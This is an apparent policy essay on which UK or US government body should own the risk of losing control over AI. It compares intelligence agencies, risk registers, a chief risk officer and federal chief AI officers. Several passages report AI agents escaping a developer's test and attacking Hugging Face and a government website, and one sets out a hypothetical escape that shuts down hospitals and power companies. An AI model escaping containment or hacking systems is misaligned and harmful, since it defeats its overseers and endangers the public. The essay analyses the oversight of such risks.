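The US deliberately limits what intelligence agencies can do at home. In the 1970s, the Senate's Church Committee found that the CIA and NSA had spied on Americans. US law now generally requires the government to get a court order before wiretapping an American for intelligence purposes, and the court must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An AI company whose test went wrong is neither. The CIA has no police or subpoena powers. The FBI works domestically and belongs to the intelligence community, but the main hacking statute is poorly suited to accidents.

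British law is a little more flexible. MI5's founding statute tasks it with protecting national security, "in particular" from spying, terrorism, sabotage and similar threats. The list is not exhaustive, so an AI accident could arguably qualify. But MI5 cannot arrest anybody or order a company to change how it tests models. Extending MI5's powers to cover AI companies would let an intelligence agency investigate domestic firms that nobody suspects of a crime, which is hard to justify if a civilian inspector could do the same work.

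Secrecy has benefits. A detailed account of how an agent escaped could help someone cause another escape, and companies may tell an agency more if it won't publish what they say. But other developers can't fix a weakness they haven't heard about. If METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack had been classified, outsiders might still believe that the agents were mainly stealing answers.

Public scrutiny would also be weaker. Intelligence committees in Congress and Parliament can question the agencies, but they do much of it in private. The public would struggle to find out whether an agency had missed a warning, and independent researchers could not check its tests.

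**The agencies' own interest in powerful AI** is probably the hardest problem to solve. In March 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence was writing policy and standards to speed up AI adoption in the spy agencies, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026). This is reasonable, since analysts need good tools. But a model that can find unknown flaws in software is both dangerous and valuable as a weapon, and an agency that owned the risk would have to choose between containing the model and using it.

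The NSA faced a similar choice when it found a flaw in Microsoft Windows, which it used for spying for years without telling the company. Then a hacking tool based on the flaw leaked, and in May 2017 attackers used it in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted hospitals across England. Microsoft had released a fix two months earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. The US government has a process for weighing whether to disclose such flaws, and the NSA has said that it discloses most of those it reviews. But an agency that gains from keeping a danger secret shouldn't be the only one to decide who hears about it.

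### A civilian lead with classified help

Most of these objections are weaker if a civilian body owns the risk with support from a security agency. The civilian body would have the legal right of access, write the rules and order a shutdown. The security agency would supply intelligence, test models on classified networks and help to contain an escaped agent. The US review of new models already divides the work in a similar way, but it lacks legal authority. Curi reports that the Commerce Department manages the review, and DiMolfetta reports that the NSA has a key role in the testing.

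The two bodies would sometimes disagree. If the NSA thought a model was dangerous but would not share its evidence, the civilian lead would have to stop a product on trust or ignore the warning. A law could reduce this problem by guaranteeing that the lead's senior staff see the evidence and leaving the decision to them. The intelligence authorization bill would place a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department, presumably to protect the department from foreign spies, but the office could also make secret evidence easier to share.

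**Cleared evaluators** could work for the civilian body or for independent testing organisations. Their security clearances would let them read classified threat reports and examine a company's models with those threats in mind. This would suit the evaluators whom the SAFE AI Act would place inside companies. However, clearances can take months to obtain, and the government can withdraw them. An evaluator who fears losing a clearance may hesitate to criticise the agency that sponsors it, so evaluators would need a right of appeal.

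**Tiers of disclosure** would deal with much of the secrecy problem. Instead of a choice between publishing everything and nothing, different people would get what they need at different times. A workable version might look like this:

| Who is told | What they learn | When |
|---|---|---|
| Victims and cyber defenders | Signs of the intrusion and how to block it | At once |
| The civilian lead, cleared evaluators and legislators on the relevant committees | The full record, including classified parts | Within days |
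| Other AI developers | The cause and the fix | As soon as it is safe |
| The public | Which company was involved, what harm resulted and what must change | Within weeks, with a fuller report later |

The public tier is the most likely to be delayed, because an agency can nearly always find a reason to wait. The law would therefore need to set a publication deadline and let the civilian lead overrule the security agency when it withholds information that would not help an attacker.

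## The case for ownership at the centre of government: risk registers and chief risk officers

Someone has to choose the civilian lead and check that it does its job, and in Britain the Cabinet Office does this. It supports the prime minister and coordinates government departments. Its main tool is the National Risk Register, a public list of serious dangers to the country, with a department in charge of each. Supporters of central ownership argue that departments look after their own subjects, so only an office above them is likely to notice a risk that belongs to none of them.

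### How the National Risk Register works

The newest edition, the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, came out on 14 July. It is the public version of a classified assessment and contains 87 separate risks and 8 linked scenarios. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (UK Government, 2026) and the Cabinet Office's progress report on *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) explain how a risk gets its rating:

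1. Officials consult experts inside and outside government to identify the risk, and a lead government department takes charge of it.
2. The department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which is the worst plausible version of the event, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.
3. It estimates how likely that scenario is. For accidents and natural hazards it looks five years ahead, and for malicious acts such as cyberattacks only two, because those threats change faster.
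4. It scores the impact on seven things: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, international order and the environment. The most severe consequences determine the score.
5. Panels of experts, each with an independent chair, challenge the result.

| Score | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | More than 25% | Catastrophic |
| 4 | 5–25% | Significant |
| 3 | 1–5% | Moderate |
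| 2 | 0.2–1% | Limited |
| 1 | Less than 0.2% | Minor |

The two scores place the risk on a five-by-five grid. A pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, for instance, scores 4 for likelihood and 5 for impact.

The lead department is usually the one that already makes policy on the subject. According to the UK Government's *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), the department must watch for the risk, assess it, try to prevent it, prepare for it, and lead the response and recovery. Its secretary of state answers to Parliament for the results. These are most of a risk owner's jobs, but a department can make rules or punish companies only if it already has the legal power to do so.

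Listing a risk on the register can change how government prepares for it. In April 2010, ash from an Icelandic volcano closed about 300 European airports and disrupted the journeys of 7 million people. The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) notes that although Icelandic volcanoes erupt often, the 2008 and 2010 registers did not mention them. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told the committee that nobody had thought about the risk. Volcanic ash now has owners, with the Met Office watching for eruptions and the transport department preparing for the disruption.

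### Where AI appears

The 2026 register treats AI mainly as something that makes other dangers worse, for example by automating cyberattacks. The government added seven risks this year, none of which is loss of control over AI. Defence Online (2026) links the additions partly to AI's effect on cyberattacks. Four concern digital systems: a cyberattack on the water supply, a cyberattack on data infrastructure, other disruption to that infrastructure, and a general digital failure like the global IT outage of July 2024. The other three are interference in democracy, disruption of the criminal justice system and accidental damage to the gas network.

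The previous edition had no such entry either. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios. The minister Dan Jarvis replied in a written answer that the 2025 register referred to AI as a chronic risk and that the government kept all risks under review. The government leaves some sensitive risks out of the public version, so the classified assessment may contain a loss-of-control scenario, but in that case the public cannot find out which department owns it.

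The register covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. Chronic risks are long-term problems that gradually erode the economy, security or people's way of life. The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 of them, including climate change and antimicrobial resistance. It does not score their likelihood, on the grounds that such scores are less effective for slow, systemic problems. It draws instead on a review of research, workshops on possible futures and mapping of how the risks might affect one another.

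The analysis has an entry for AI that focuses on frontier models. It covers biased decisions, fraud, disinformation, cyberattacks, bioweapons, lost jobs and a possible arms race, and warns that AI may advance faster than safety measures. It does not mention loss of control or name a department responsible for AI. The government plans a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which could be as late as 2029.

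Treating AI as a chronic risk makes sense for job losses, which would build up over years, but less so for an escaped agent. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face is a single event that needs an immediate response. When the government removed chronic risks from the 2023 register, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, wanted a timely assessment of them that looked 15 to 25 years ahead and included extreme risks. The government has since produced the assessment, but its AI entry leaves out the most extreme risk.

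Jarvis's answer did mention a separate AI risk register at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which included loss-of-control scenarios. Five months later the government abolished DSIT.

It is unclear who owns the risk now. The UK Government's *Machinery of Government changes*, a fact sheet on the reorganisation, assigns AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office is therefore the most likely owner, but the fact sheet does not mention the AI risk register. The official list of lead departments doesn't identify an owner either, because it dates from 2023 and none of its 46 types of emergency is about AI. In June the Cabinet Office minister Angela Eagle promised updated guidance this year, according to Hansard's *National Resilience Planning* (2026). That would be an obvious place to name an owner.

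If it is unclear which department should lead in an emergency, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister on whom to appoint and coordinates the response until the appointment is made. Somebody would therefore take charge if an agent escaped, but work to prevent the escape would have to start much earlier.

The problem also predates the reorganisation. Another question in February was about how the government coordinated its preparations for loss of control. In his written answer, Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, described AISI's research and a fund of up to £27 million for research into AI that does what people intend. He did not name any arrangement for coordinating departments.

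### One scenario at two likelihoods

The CLTR's *Preparing for AI Emergencies* (Whittaker, September 2025) warned that the risk of major AI incidents, including disruption to critical infrastructure, was growing. Suppose AI agents escape from a developer's test in London, copy themselves to rented servers, and shut down computers at hospitals and power companies across the country for two weeks, at a cost to the country of £20 billion. If the assessors give this scenario the highest impact score, they then have to estimate the chance of it happening within five years.

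| | If the chance is 0.1% | If the chance is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood score | 1 | 3 or 4, because 5% is the border between them |
| Place on the grid | With the least likely catastrophes | At a score of 4, beside a pandemic and the loss of drinking water |
| Expected cost over five years | £20 million | £1 billion |
| New legal powers over the developer | None | None |

At 5%, ministers could hardly defend having no plan. Hospitals would have a reason to practise working without their computers, and the Treasury to pay for prevention. At 0.1%, the scenario might not get onto the grid, because assessors leave out highly unlikely extremes. They might replace it with something milder, such as one hospital losing its computers for a weekend, and the register would then include loss of control but not the version that worries people most.

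Choosing between the two numbers is very hard. Assessors can count past floods, but no catastrophe of this kind has happened, so two competent panels could easily disagree by a factor of fifty. The score also depends on how they classify the event. If a spy had sabotaged the model to make it escape, they would look only two years ahead. If the danger stays constant, a 5% chance over five years is about a 2% chance over two, which clearly scores 3.

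Neither rating would give anyone the power to act. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the National Energy System Operator, which runs the grid, to restore supplies. The department that owned the loss-of-control risk could warn hospitals, rehearse a response and ask the developer for information, but it could not inspect the developer's test environment or order the company to switch off its agents.

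Under the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, ministers can make emergency regulations, which might include an order to shut down a model, but only when a serious emergency has happened or is about to happen. The regulations lapse after 30 days at most. They might help to stop an agent that had already escaped, but Parliament would have to pass a law to allow routine inspections. A high rating in the register would help ministers argue for that law, which may be the most useful thing the register could do about loss of control.

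### The case for a chief risk officer

The House of Lords set up its risk committee during the Covid-19 pandemic, which had exposed weaknesses in the risk register. The 2017 edition had projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. The committee found that the system was biased against unlikely but very harmful events, and that scoring likelihood and impact could create false confidence.

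Governments have little incentive to prepare for rare disasters, so better scores would not have solved the whole problem. The statistician David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman told the committee that any one of these disasters is unlikely to happen during a particular government's term, so preparing for it rarely brings a political benefit. Even the cabinet subcommittee responsible for such threats stopped work in July 2019, a few months before the pandemic began.

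Oliver Letwin, a former cabinet minister, told the committee that creating a minister for resilience would fail because no such minister would be senior enough to make the chancellor spend money on something "that is not happening". The committee agreed that neither a new minister nor a new agency would be enough to fix the incentives. It proposed an Office for Preparedness and Resilience outside the ministries, under a government chief risk officer. The office would set standards, audit the government's preparations, publish independent analysis and keep a library of lessons from past emergencies. A standing council of experts would advise and challenge it.

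A chief risk officer would compare the list of risks with the list of owners, find that loss of control over AI had no clear owner, and report this publicly until the prime minister chose an owner. The officer would not own the risk. This is a modest job, but no one in the British government clearly has it now.

Ord and Mercer (2021), in *Future Proof*, made a similar case for the CLTR. *Extreme Risks Working Paper 2021-1* (2021), from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, estimates what the new bodies would cost. Their design borrows the "three lines of defence" that many companies use:

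- Departments own the risks and manage them day to day. Ord, in *Written evidence (RSK0033)*, proposed specialist units for this, including one in the defence ministry to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.
- A chief risk officer, with an Office for Risk Management, checks the departments' work.
- An independent institute audits the whole system.

The government agreed with the "spirit" of the Lords report in its reply, *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (Cabinet Office, 2022). Later that year it created a Head of Resilience to lead and coordinate resilience work across government. But the post is inside the Cabinet Office, so its holder is badly placed to criticise that department in public. A peer was still calling for a chief risk officer in a Lords debate in January 2023 (Parallel Parliament, 2023). In evidence on the UK Parliament website, a witness told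 another committee that the appointment "has not happened".

*Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office* (Markson, 2025) reports that the UK's Covid-19 inquiry wanted to abolish the lead department model for emergencies that affect the whole country at once. The government kept the model but gave the Cabinet Office a stronger role in such emergencies. Its more substantial reply was that departments have the expertise and know the people in their sectors, and that duplicating their work at the centre would cause confusion.

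That is a good argument in the case of power cuts, since the energy department works with the grid operator all the time, but it is much weaker for loss of control. DSIT, the department with the closest ties to AI developers, no longer exists. The officials who know the developers best work for AISI, which is now at the centre of government.

Ministers could ignore a chief risk officer, which is why Letwin and Spiegelhalter wanted the watchdog to have a basis in law. The Climate Change Committee is a useful model. It reports to Parliament every year on the government's progress, and the law requires ministers to respond. A chief risk officer with the same right could embarrass ministers who left a risk without an owner, though the government could still reply that it had no plans to appoint one.

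### What the United States tried

Congress required a national assessment of catastrophic risks but did not create a chief risk officer. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, sponsored by Senators Rob Portman and Gary Peters, became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defence bill. It required the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to assess dangers that could set back civilisation worldwide. The first assessment was due within a year and must be repeated every ten years, with expert estimates for the next 30 years. The act also called for plans to protect civilians after a catastrophe.

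RAND, a research organisation that does much work for the US government, published the assessment in October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. It examined asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe pandemics, nuclear war, rapid climate change and AI. It concluded that the overall risk had been growing and would probably keep growing over the next decade, and that human activity was driving the last four risks. Its list of possible harms from AI included humans losing power to AI systems, a danger that Britain's public documents leave out.

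The American approach also covers a much longer period than the British register, which stops at five years. But ten years between assessments is far too long for AI. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face less than two years after RAND published its assessment, and the next isn't due until the 2030s. Britain, by contrast, published new editions of its register in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

The bigger difference is in who is responsible for a risk after it has been assessed. Britain expects each risk on its register to have a lead department. The American act made two officials responsible for studying all the risks together and planning for the aftermath, but gave neither of them authority over AI companies. FEMA is good at bringing food and shelter to people after a disaster, but it has no particular expertise in preventing an AI agent from escaping. When the attack came, the United States had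 an official assessment of catastrophic risk from AI, but nobody in government owned the risk of loss of control.

### Britain moves AI to the centre

On 22 July 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would break up DSIT and move AI policy to the centre. It created an Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which includes Downing Street, the core of the Cabinet Office and a new AI Taskforce.

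The UK Government gives its reasons in *AI to power change at the heart of government*. It wants the Taskforce to transform public services and increase growth, and compares it to the pandemic's Vaccines Taskforce, whose success it credits to an "empowered unit" with clear accountability to the prime minister. Patrick Vallance, who chairs the new Taskforce, was the government's chief scientific adviser during the pandemic. The government also argues that technology is no longer a separate sector, because all of industry and every public service depend on it.

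The comparison with vaccines supports putting urgent work close to the prime minister. But the Vaccines Taskforce had one measurable goal, to get vaccines to the public, and could pursue it largely by signing contracts with companies. Nobody can buy protection from loss of control over AI this way. The AI Taskforce, by contrast, has several goals, most of which concern growth and wider use of AI.

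Its lines of accountability are more complicated than the comparison suggests:

| Person | Role |
|---|---|
| Patrick Vallance | Chairs the Taskforce and reports to the prime minister |
| Kanishka Narayan | AI minister; leads the Taskforce and attends Cabinet |
| Antonia Romeo | Cabinet Secretary, the most senior civil servant; the Taskforce reports to her and Narayan |
| Louise Haigh | First Secretary of State; the Taskforce is based with her |

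If an agent escaped, Parliament could reasonably summon any of them, or the head of AISI.

In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a commentary for the Institute for Government, Dunlop calls the break-up of DSIT a mistake. Dunlop writes that reorganisations can cost hundreds of millions of pounds through new IT systems, adjustments to civil servants' pay and lost productivity. DSIT was only three years old and had just got through the disruption of being set up. The break-up also creates uncertainty for the businesses and research institutions that relied on the department.

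Dunlop also complains that responsibilities are now split. DSIT could consider AI together with other new technologies, digital infrastructure and the government's own computer systems, but its work has gone to three departments with broader briefs. Narayan has responsibilities in two departments, but neither hosts the Government Digital Service, which builds the government's online services and now includes its AI incubator. That service struggled to change how other departments worked when it was in the Cabinet Office, so being at the centre does not guarantee influence.

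These are strong criticisms of the plan to spread AI through the public sector. They apply less directly to loss of control, because AISI moved as a unit and its work depends little on the Government Digital Service. Dunlop also concedes that DSIT had trouble getting other departments to listen at first, which supports ownership at the centre. AISI's November letter on the use of AI to build better AI reached Burnham quickly. It might have taken longer to reach him through a technology minister, though Burnham could have read it wherever AISI was based.

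Dunlop urges Burnham to make responsibilities clearer if he wants the new structure to last. For loss of control, Burnham could start by naming the minister who owns the risk and publishing the scenario the minister has to prepare for. If that minister is in the Cabinet Office, the department will own the risk, run the register that rates it and decide whether the owner is the right one. An independent chief risk officer would then be more useful than when the Lords committee proposed one, because the Cabinet Office would otherwise be checking its own work.

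## Can officials who promote AI use also own its risks?

The Cabinet Office would be checking its own work, as US federal agencies already do. Since 2024, each agency has had to name a chief AI officer, who is supposed to get the agency to use more AI and also keep that use safe. These officers have authority only over the AI that their own agency uses, so they do not own AI risk in general.

### Two memos

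The officers' duties come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets management rules for federal agencies. The Biden administration issued the first full set in March 2024 in *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, known as OMB memo M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced it in April 2025 with OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which was still in force in late 2026. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document the safeguards the new memo requires.

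| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer's duties | 21, of which four are about promoting AI and seven about managing risk | 10, with most of the risk work grouped under one of them |
| Minimum rank at major agencies | Senior executive | Senior executive |
| Minimum rank elsewhere | GS-15, the top grade of the general pay scale | GS-14 |
| Must AI be a main part of the job? | Yes, at major agencies | No |
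| Main safeguards for risky uses | Testing, impact assessment, independent review, monitoring, staff training, human oversight and appeals | Much the same |
| Must the agency tell people when AI contributed to a decision against them? | Yes | No |
| Must it let people opt out of AI decisions? | Yes, where practicable | No |
| What happens if a risky use lacks the safeguards? | The agency must stop it, unless it has a waiver or extension | The agency must stop it, unless it has a waiver or is a pilot |

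*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) finds surprising continuity between the two memos. Friedler contributed to the first memo, so is not a neutral judge of how much of it survived, but the texts support the claim. Even the promotional role predates the Trump administration, since M-24-10 told officers to advocate for AI's benefits inside their agencies and to the public.

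The emphasis did shift toward promoting AI use. M-25-21 calls for each officer to "champion" the agency's AI goals, and a White House fact sheet covered by MeriTalk describes them as "change agents and AI advocates". Greg Barbaccia, then the federal chief information officer, blamed agencies' slow adoption of AI largely on "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" (White House, 2025).

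Both memos let the officer waive a safeguard for a particular system if the officer finds in writing that following the rule would increase risks overall or be an unacceptable obstacle to critical work. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, renew it every year and normally publish a summary. M-25-21 also lets the officer approve small, temporary pilots that are exempt from the safeguards. The person whose job is to champion AI therefore decides when the agency can use it without the usual protections. Among other checks, somebody who did not help develop the system must review its impact assessment, and at major agencies the deputy secretary chairs a board that oversees AI.

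An agency doesn't need a waiver if it decides that a use isn't risky. M-25-21 requires safeguards only for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. In August 2026 the federal personnel office advised that AI used to help evaluate job applicants probably falls outside this category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). That reading is defensible if a person actually makes the decision. But a busy recruiter may simply accept the software's assessment, which would then determine who gets the job without the safeguards.

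### Who holds the job

Many of the officers have another job. GovCIO Media & Research's *Why Federal Tech Leaders Are Wearing Many Hats* found that at least 11 of the 15 cabinet departments combined some of their top technology posts. The same outlet's list of officers, *Who's in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*, was last updated on 19 October 2026. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that President Trump ordered agencies to use instead of "AI" in September.) A count of the 15 departments on that list gives:

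- eight whose AI chief also runs data, technology or IT;
- four (Energy, Homeland Security, Housing and Justice) for which the outlet could not identify a chief AI officer;
- two, Veterans Affairs and Interior, with an acting officer and an officer who may have moved to another job;
- one, the Treasury, that clearly has a permanent officer with no other post.

A chief information officer who also serves as AI officer usually controls the IT budget and can get a system switched off, which a separate AI officer with no staff might struggle to do. But the second job takes time, and urgent IT problems will tend to take priority over reviewing a model that seems to be working.

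Turnover among AI chiefs is also high. Between June and October 2026, those at the Food and Drug Administration, the Federal Trade Commission, Homeland Security and the Social Security Administration left or announced their departure. Barbaccia, who was also the federal chief AI officer, was due to leave at the end of August (DiMolfetta 2026, *Greg Barbaccia to leave federal CIO role at end of August*). The national cybersecurity agency, CISA, has had no known AI chief since February 2025.

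The best recent audit covers the Pentagon, where a single office is in charge of developing and deploying AI and also oversees whether the military uses it responsibly. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found problems with the office's staffing and coordination (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). As of February 2026, the office had filled only three of its 10 authorised oversight positions (Oliverio, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026). That month the department reported 378 uses of AI, or 126 for each filled position. GAO told the office to define who does what in its forum for resolving problems with responsible AI, and how often the forum should meet.

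The audit does not show that the joint mandate caused these results. One would expect them if promoting AI crowded out overseeing it, particularly as the Pentagon adopted a strategy in January that puts speed first, but an office that only did oversight might also have had trouble hiring.

Australia has tried to separate the two roles. Its agencies already had "accountable officials" for the responsible use of AI when the government told them to appoint chief AI officers as well, mainly to drive adoption. iTnews' *Federal chief AI officer roles set to go to existing APS staffers* reports that some officials could hold both posts, in which case the separate titles would achieve little.

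### A faulty model and an escaped agent

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to spot fraud, and the model wrongly stops payments to thousands of disabled people. Chief AI officers exist to deal with this kind of failure. Now suppose a frontier developer's AI agents escape from a test and try to break into the same agency's website.

| Job | The agency's own fraud model | The developer's escaped agents |
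|---|---|---|
| Detect | The officer keeps a list of the agency's AI uses and sets up monitoring | The agency sees only what reaches its own systems |
| Assess | The officer can have the model tested and reviewed | The officer can ask the company what happened |
| Set rules | The officer sets up the process that staff must follow | No role |
| Stop or punish | The officer can revoke a waiver, and the agency must stop using a model that lacks the safeguards | No power over the company |
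| Respond | The agency must give claimants a timely human review, where appropriate | The officer can help security staff protect the site |

Even in the first case, the protection has weakened, because since 2025 the memo has not required the agency to tell claimants that AI contributed to the decision. Some will therefore not know to complain about a faulty model.

In the second case, the officer has almost no authority. M-25-21 "governs only agencies' own use of AI" and excludes regulation of AI that other people use. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) describes a similar case. In September 2026, the research lab Transluce found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried a rudimentary hack on a website of the Education Department's civil rights office. The attempt failed, and the department found no effect on its site or databases.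 The department's chief technology officer is also its lead AI officer, but that role does not include the authority to inspect OpenAI's tests.

The officer does have some influence as a customer. Brookings' *From governance to execution in federal AI policy* counts 1,743 federal AI contracts in 2026, up from 472 in 2022. If many agencies threatened to stop buying from a developer with poor containment, the developer would probably listen. However, a contract normally covers the product the agency buys, not the company's internal experiments. An officer who cancelled a useful contract over a test in San Francisco would also be failing at the other half of the job, getting the agency to use AI.

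### How a list of AI leads hides a gap

A legislator who asks which official is responsible for AI can get a long list of names. GovCIO's list includes Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, and officials who manage their agencies' chatbots and data. Every agency can truthfully say it has someone in charge of AI, but perhaps none of these officials is in charge of the risk the legislator has in mind.

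The title of chief AI officer can be misleading. At the Commerce Department, the post does not cover the department's most important decisions about frontier AI. The department houses CAISI, and in June its secretary used export controls to cut off foreign access to two of Anthropic's models. Brian Epley is both chief AI officer and chief information officer, but M-25-21 gives the chief AI officer no role in CAISI's work or in export controls.

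Chief AI officers have no powers over AI developers, and meeting as the CAIO Council does not give them any. The council's *Chief Artificial Intelligence Officers Council* page describes a body that works to improve the government's own IT and AI practices. It can, for example, spread a good method for testing fraud models from one agency to the next.

Legislators would do better to ask which official could order a developer to stop a test, and under what law. In the United States, few officials, and perhaps none, have that power.

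### Does combining promotion and regulation cause failure?

Making the same officials responsible for promoting a technology and managing its risks has a bad reputation. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1974 and created a separate nuclear regulator. Critics had argued that an agency trying to build an industry would be too easy on it.

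In *Structured to Fail?* (2017), public policy scholar Christopher Carrigan examines whether regulators do worse when they have other jobs. He first compared US federal agencies using scores that OMB gave to government programmes under President George W. Bush. Agencies that combined regulation with other work did worse on average than agencies with only one kind of job. This supports the critics, but the scores reflect OMB's view of how well programmes were planned, managed and achieving their goals, which is only loosely related to preventing disasters. Governments may also combine tasks in fields where good results are hard to get anyway.

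The study's second part is a history of the Minerals Management Service, which leased offshore areas to oil companies, collected the government's share of the revenue and regulated drilling safety. In April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11 workers and caused a vast oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. Many people blamed the agency's conflicting missions for the disaster, and the government split the agency into three.

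Carrigan thinks this diagnosis is too simple. The staff who collected revenue worked in a separate division from those who regulated drilling, so one task did not directly crowd out the other. The agency's priorities also matched those of elected politicians, who had wanted more domestic oil for years. Three weeks before the explosion, President Obama had proposed opening new areas to drilling. A separate safety regulator would have faced much of the same pressure.

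Carrigan argues that governments keep combining these tasks because the tasks often depend on each other. Officials who decide where companies may drill need to know whether drilling there would be safe, and safety staff need to know what is planned. Separating the tasks into different agencies doesn't remove the conflict between them, and it makes coordination harder. Combining them makes sense when the benefit of better coordination outweighs the harm from conflicting goals.

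By this reasoning, the case for one officer to both promote AI and manage its risks is fairly good inside the benefits agency, where both jobs involve the same model, data and staff. The case is much weaker for risks from frontier developers, because persuading a benefits office to adopt a chatbot has little to do with checking how a laboratory contains its agents. Giving both of those tasks to one official would create most of the conflict between promotion and risk management, with little gain in coordination.

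### Do officials who use AI understand it better?

Defenders of a joint role say that officials who promote AI use can also own its risks. An officer who has put a model into service has seen it fail on real cases, and knows which safeguards work and which only produce paperwork. Colleagues are also more likely to bring a project to someone who can help them than to someone who can only refuse. If they expect a refusal, they may use AI without telling anyone. Caution can also do harm, for instance when claimants wait months for a payment that a good model could have helped approve in days.

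These are good reasons to include experienced users among the people who manage an agency's own AI, but weaker reasons to put them in charge of frontier risks. An official who runs a fraud model learns little about how AI agents behave when a developer tests their hacking skills with the safeguards off. Experience inside government may become more relevant to those risks as agencies use more AI agents, and GAO already lists agentic AI among the Pentagon's uses. But an official can get that experience without also having to meet an adoption target.

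An agency could keep the joint role but reduce the conflict by letting someone else grant waivers. This could be the deputy secretary who chairs the AI board, though they may be just as keen on adoption. The agency's inspector general, who investigates waste and misconduct, could audit waivers afterwards but should not approve them. Changing who signs waivers would not help with escaped agents, because they do not involve a waiver. It would also have limited use in Britain, where the AI Taskforce is responsible for both adoption and safety and the conflict extends to national policy.

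## Can one agency handle present-day harms and catastrophic risks?

An agency with no duty to promote AI would still have competing goals, because "AI safety" covers a hiring tool that marks down women, a fraudster who clones a relative's voice and an AI agent that escapes from a test. In 2023 the British government gave all three subjects to one institute. In 2025 it took some of them away, and by autumn 2026 Parliament was arguing about which should come first.

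### Shared causes or rival claims?

People who favour a single agency argue that present-day harms and catastrophic risks have a lot in common. A model can pick up a prejudice or a habit of breaking into computers in much the same way, from training that taught it something its developers did not intend. To find either fault, an inspector needs access to the model, records of what it has done and staff who can test it. The House of Commons Library briefing *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) discusses biased medical tools, cyberattacks and superintelligence (a hypothetical AI with greater intellectual capacity than humans) together. Some harms also belong in both categories. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) counts a false intelligence report that could have escalated into war as one of AI's existing harms.

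The overlap has limits, because someone who can test a lending model for bias may know little about how to contain an AI agent.

Opponents of a single agency have two opposite fears. Some expect visible harms to crowd out rare ones, because an agency that receives thousands of complaints about fraud may never address a danger nobody complains about. Others think talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI has already hurt. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes and answers their editorial.

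### Why agencies neglect what is hard to measure

Economic theory suggests that an agency with two goals may neglect the one that is harder to measure. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) begins with a dispute over whether to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Tests can measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus for high scores may make teachers work harder but neglect whatever the tests leave out.

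In the model, a principal (the employer) hires an agent (the worker) for two tasks. The employer can measure the results of only one of them, with some error, and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus, α, for each unit of measured results. The best bonus is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on the measured and unmeasured tasks. C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured effort the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured effort. The numerator is therefore the value of the extra measured work minus the value of the work it displaces. The denominator makes the bonus smaller if the worker dislikes risk (r) or the measurement is unreliable (σ²). The last bracket reflects how quickly the burden of extra effort grows for the worker.

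The bonus should be bigger if the tasks help each other (C₁₂ is negative) and smaller if they compete. The best bonus is zero when every hour spent on one task is lost to the other and the employer cannot do without the unmeasured one. A flat wage works then only because the model assumes that people will do some work without a bonus.

Lawmakers can reward or punish government agencies through budgets, hearings and changes to their powers. *Too Many Things to Do* (Biber 2009) uses the theory to predict that agencies will underperform on goals that are hard to measure and that conflict with more measurable ones. This can happen without laziness or improper industry influence. Officials may share lawmakers' goals, but lawmakers can't be sure of that, so they judge the agency by the results they can see.

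Biber's main example is the US Forest Service, which has to supply timber, protect wildlife and provide for recreation. Timber is easy to count, while rare animals can be hard even to find. The service was slow to shift its focus away from timber after Congress told it to balance these goals. Members of Congress also kept asking for more timber, and the staff's professional training inclined them towards it, so the difficulty of measurement doesn't fully explain the delay. An AI agency that hired mostly security researchers might similarly be slow to learn how to measure discrimination.

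### An illustrative agency with 100 staff

Suppose an AI regulator divides 100 staff between two teams (all figures here are invented). One team investigates complaints about fraud and unfair decisions, and the regulator publishes the number of cases that team resolves each year. The other inspects how developers contain their AI agents. Each resolved case is worth £50,000 to the public, and a disastrous escape by an agent would cost £10 billion.

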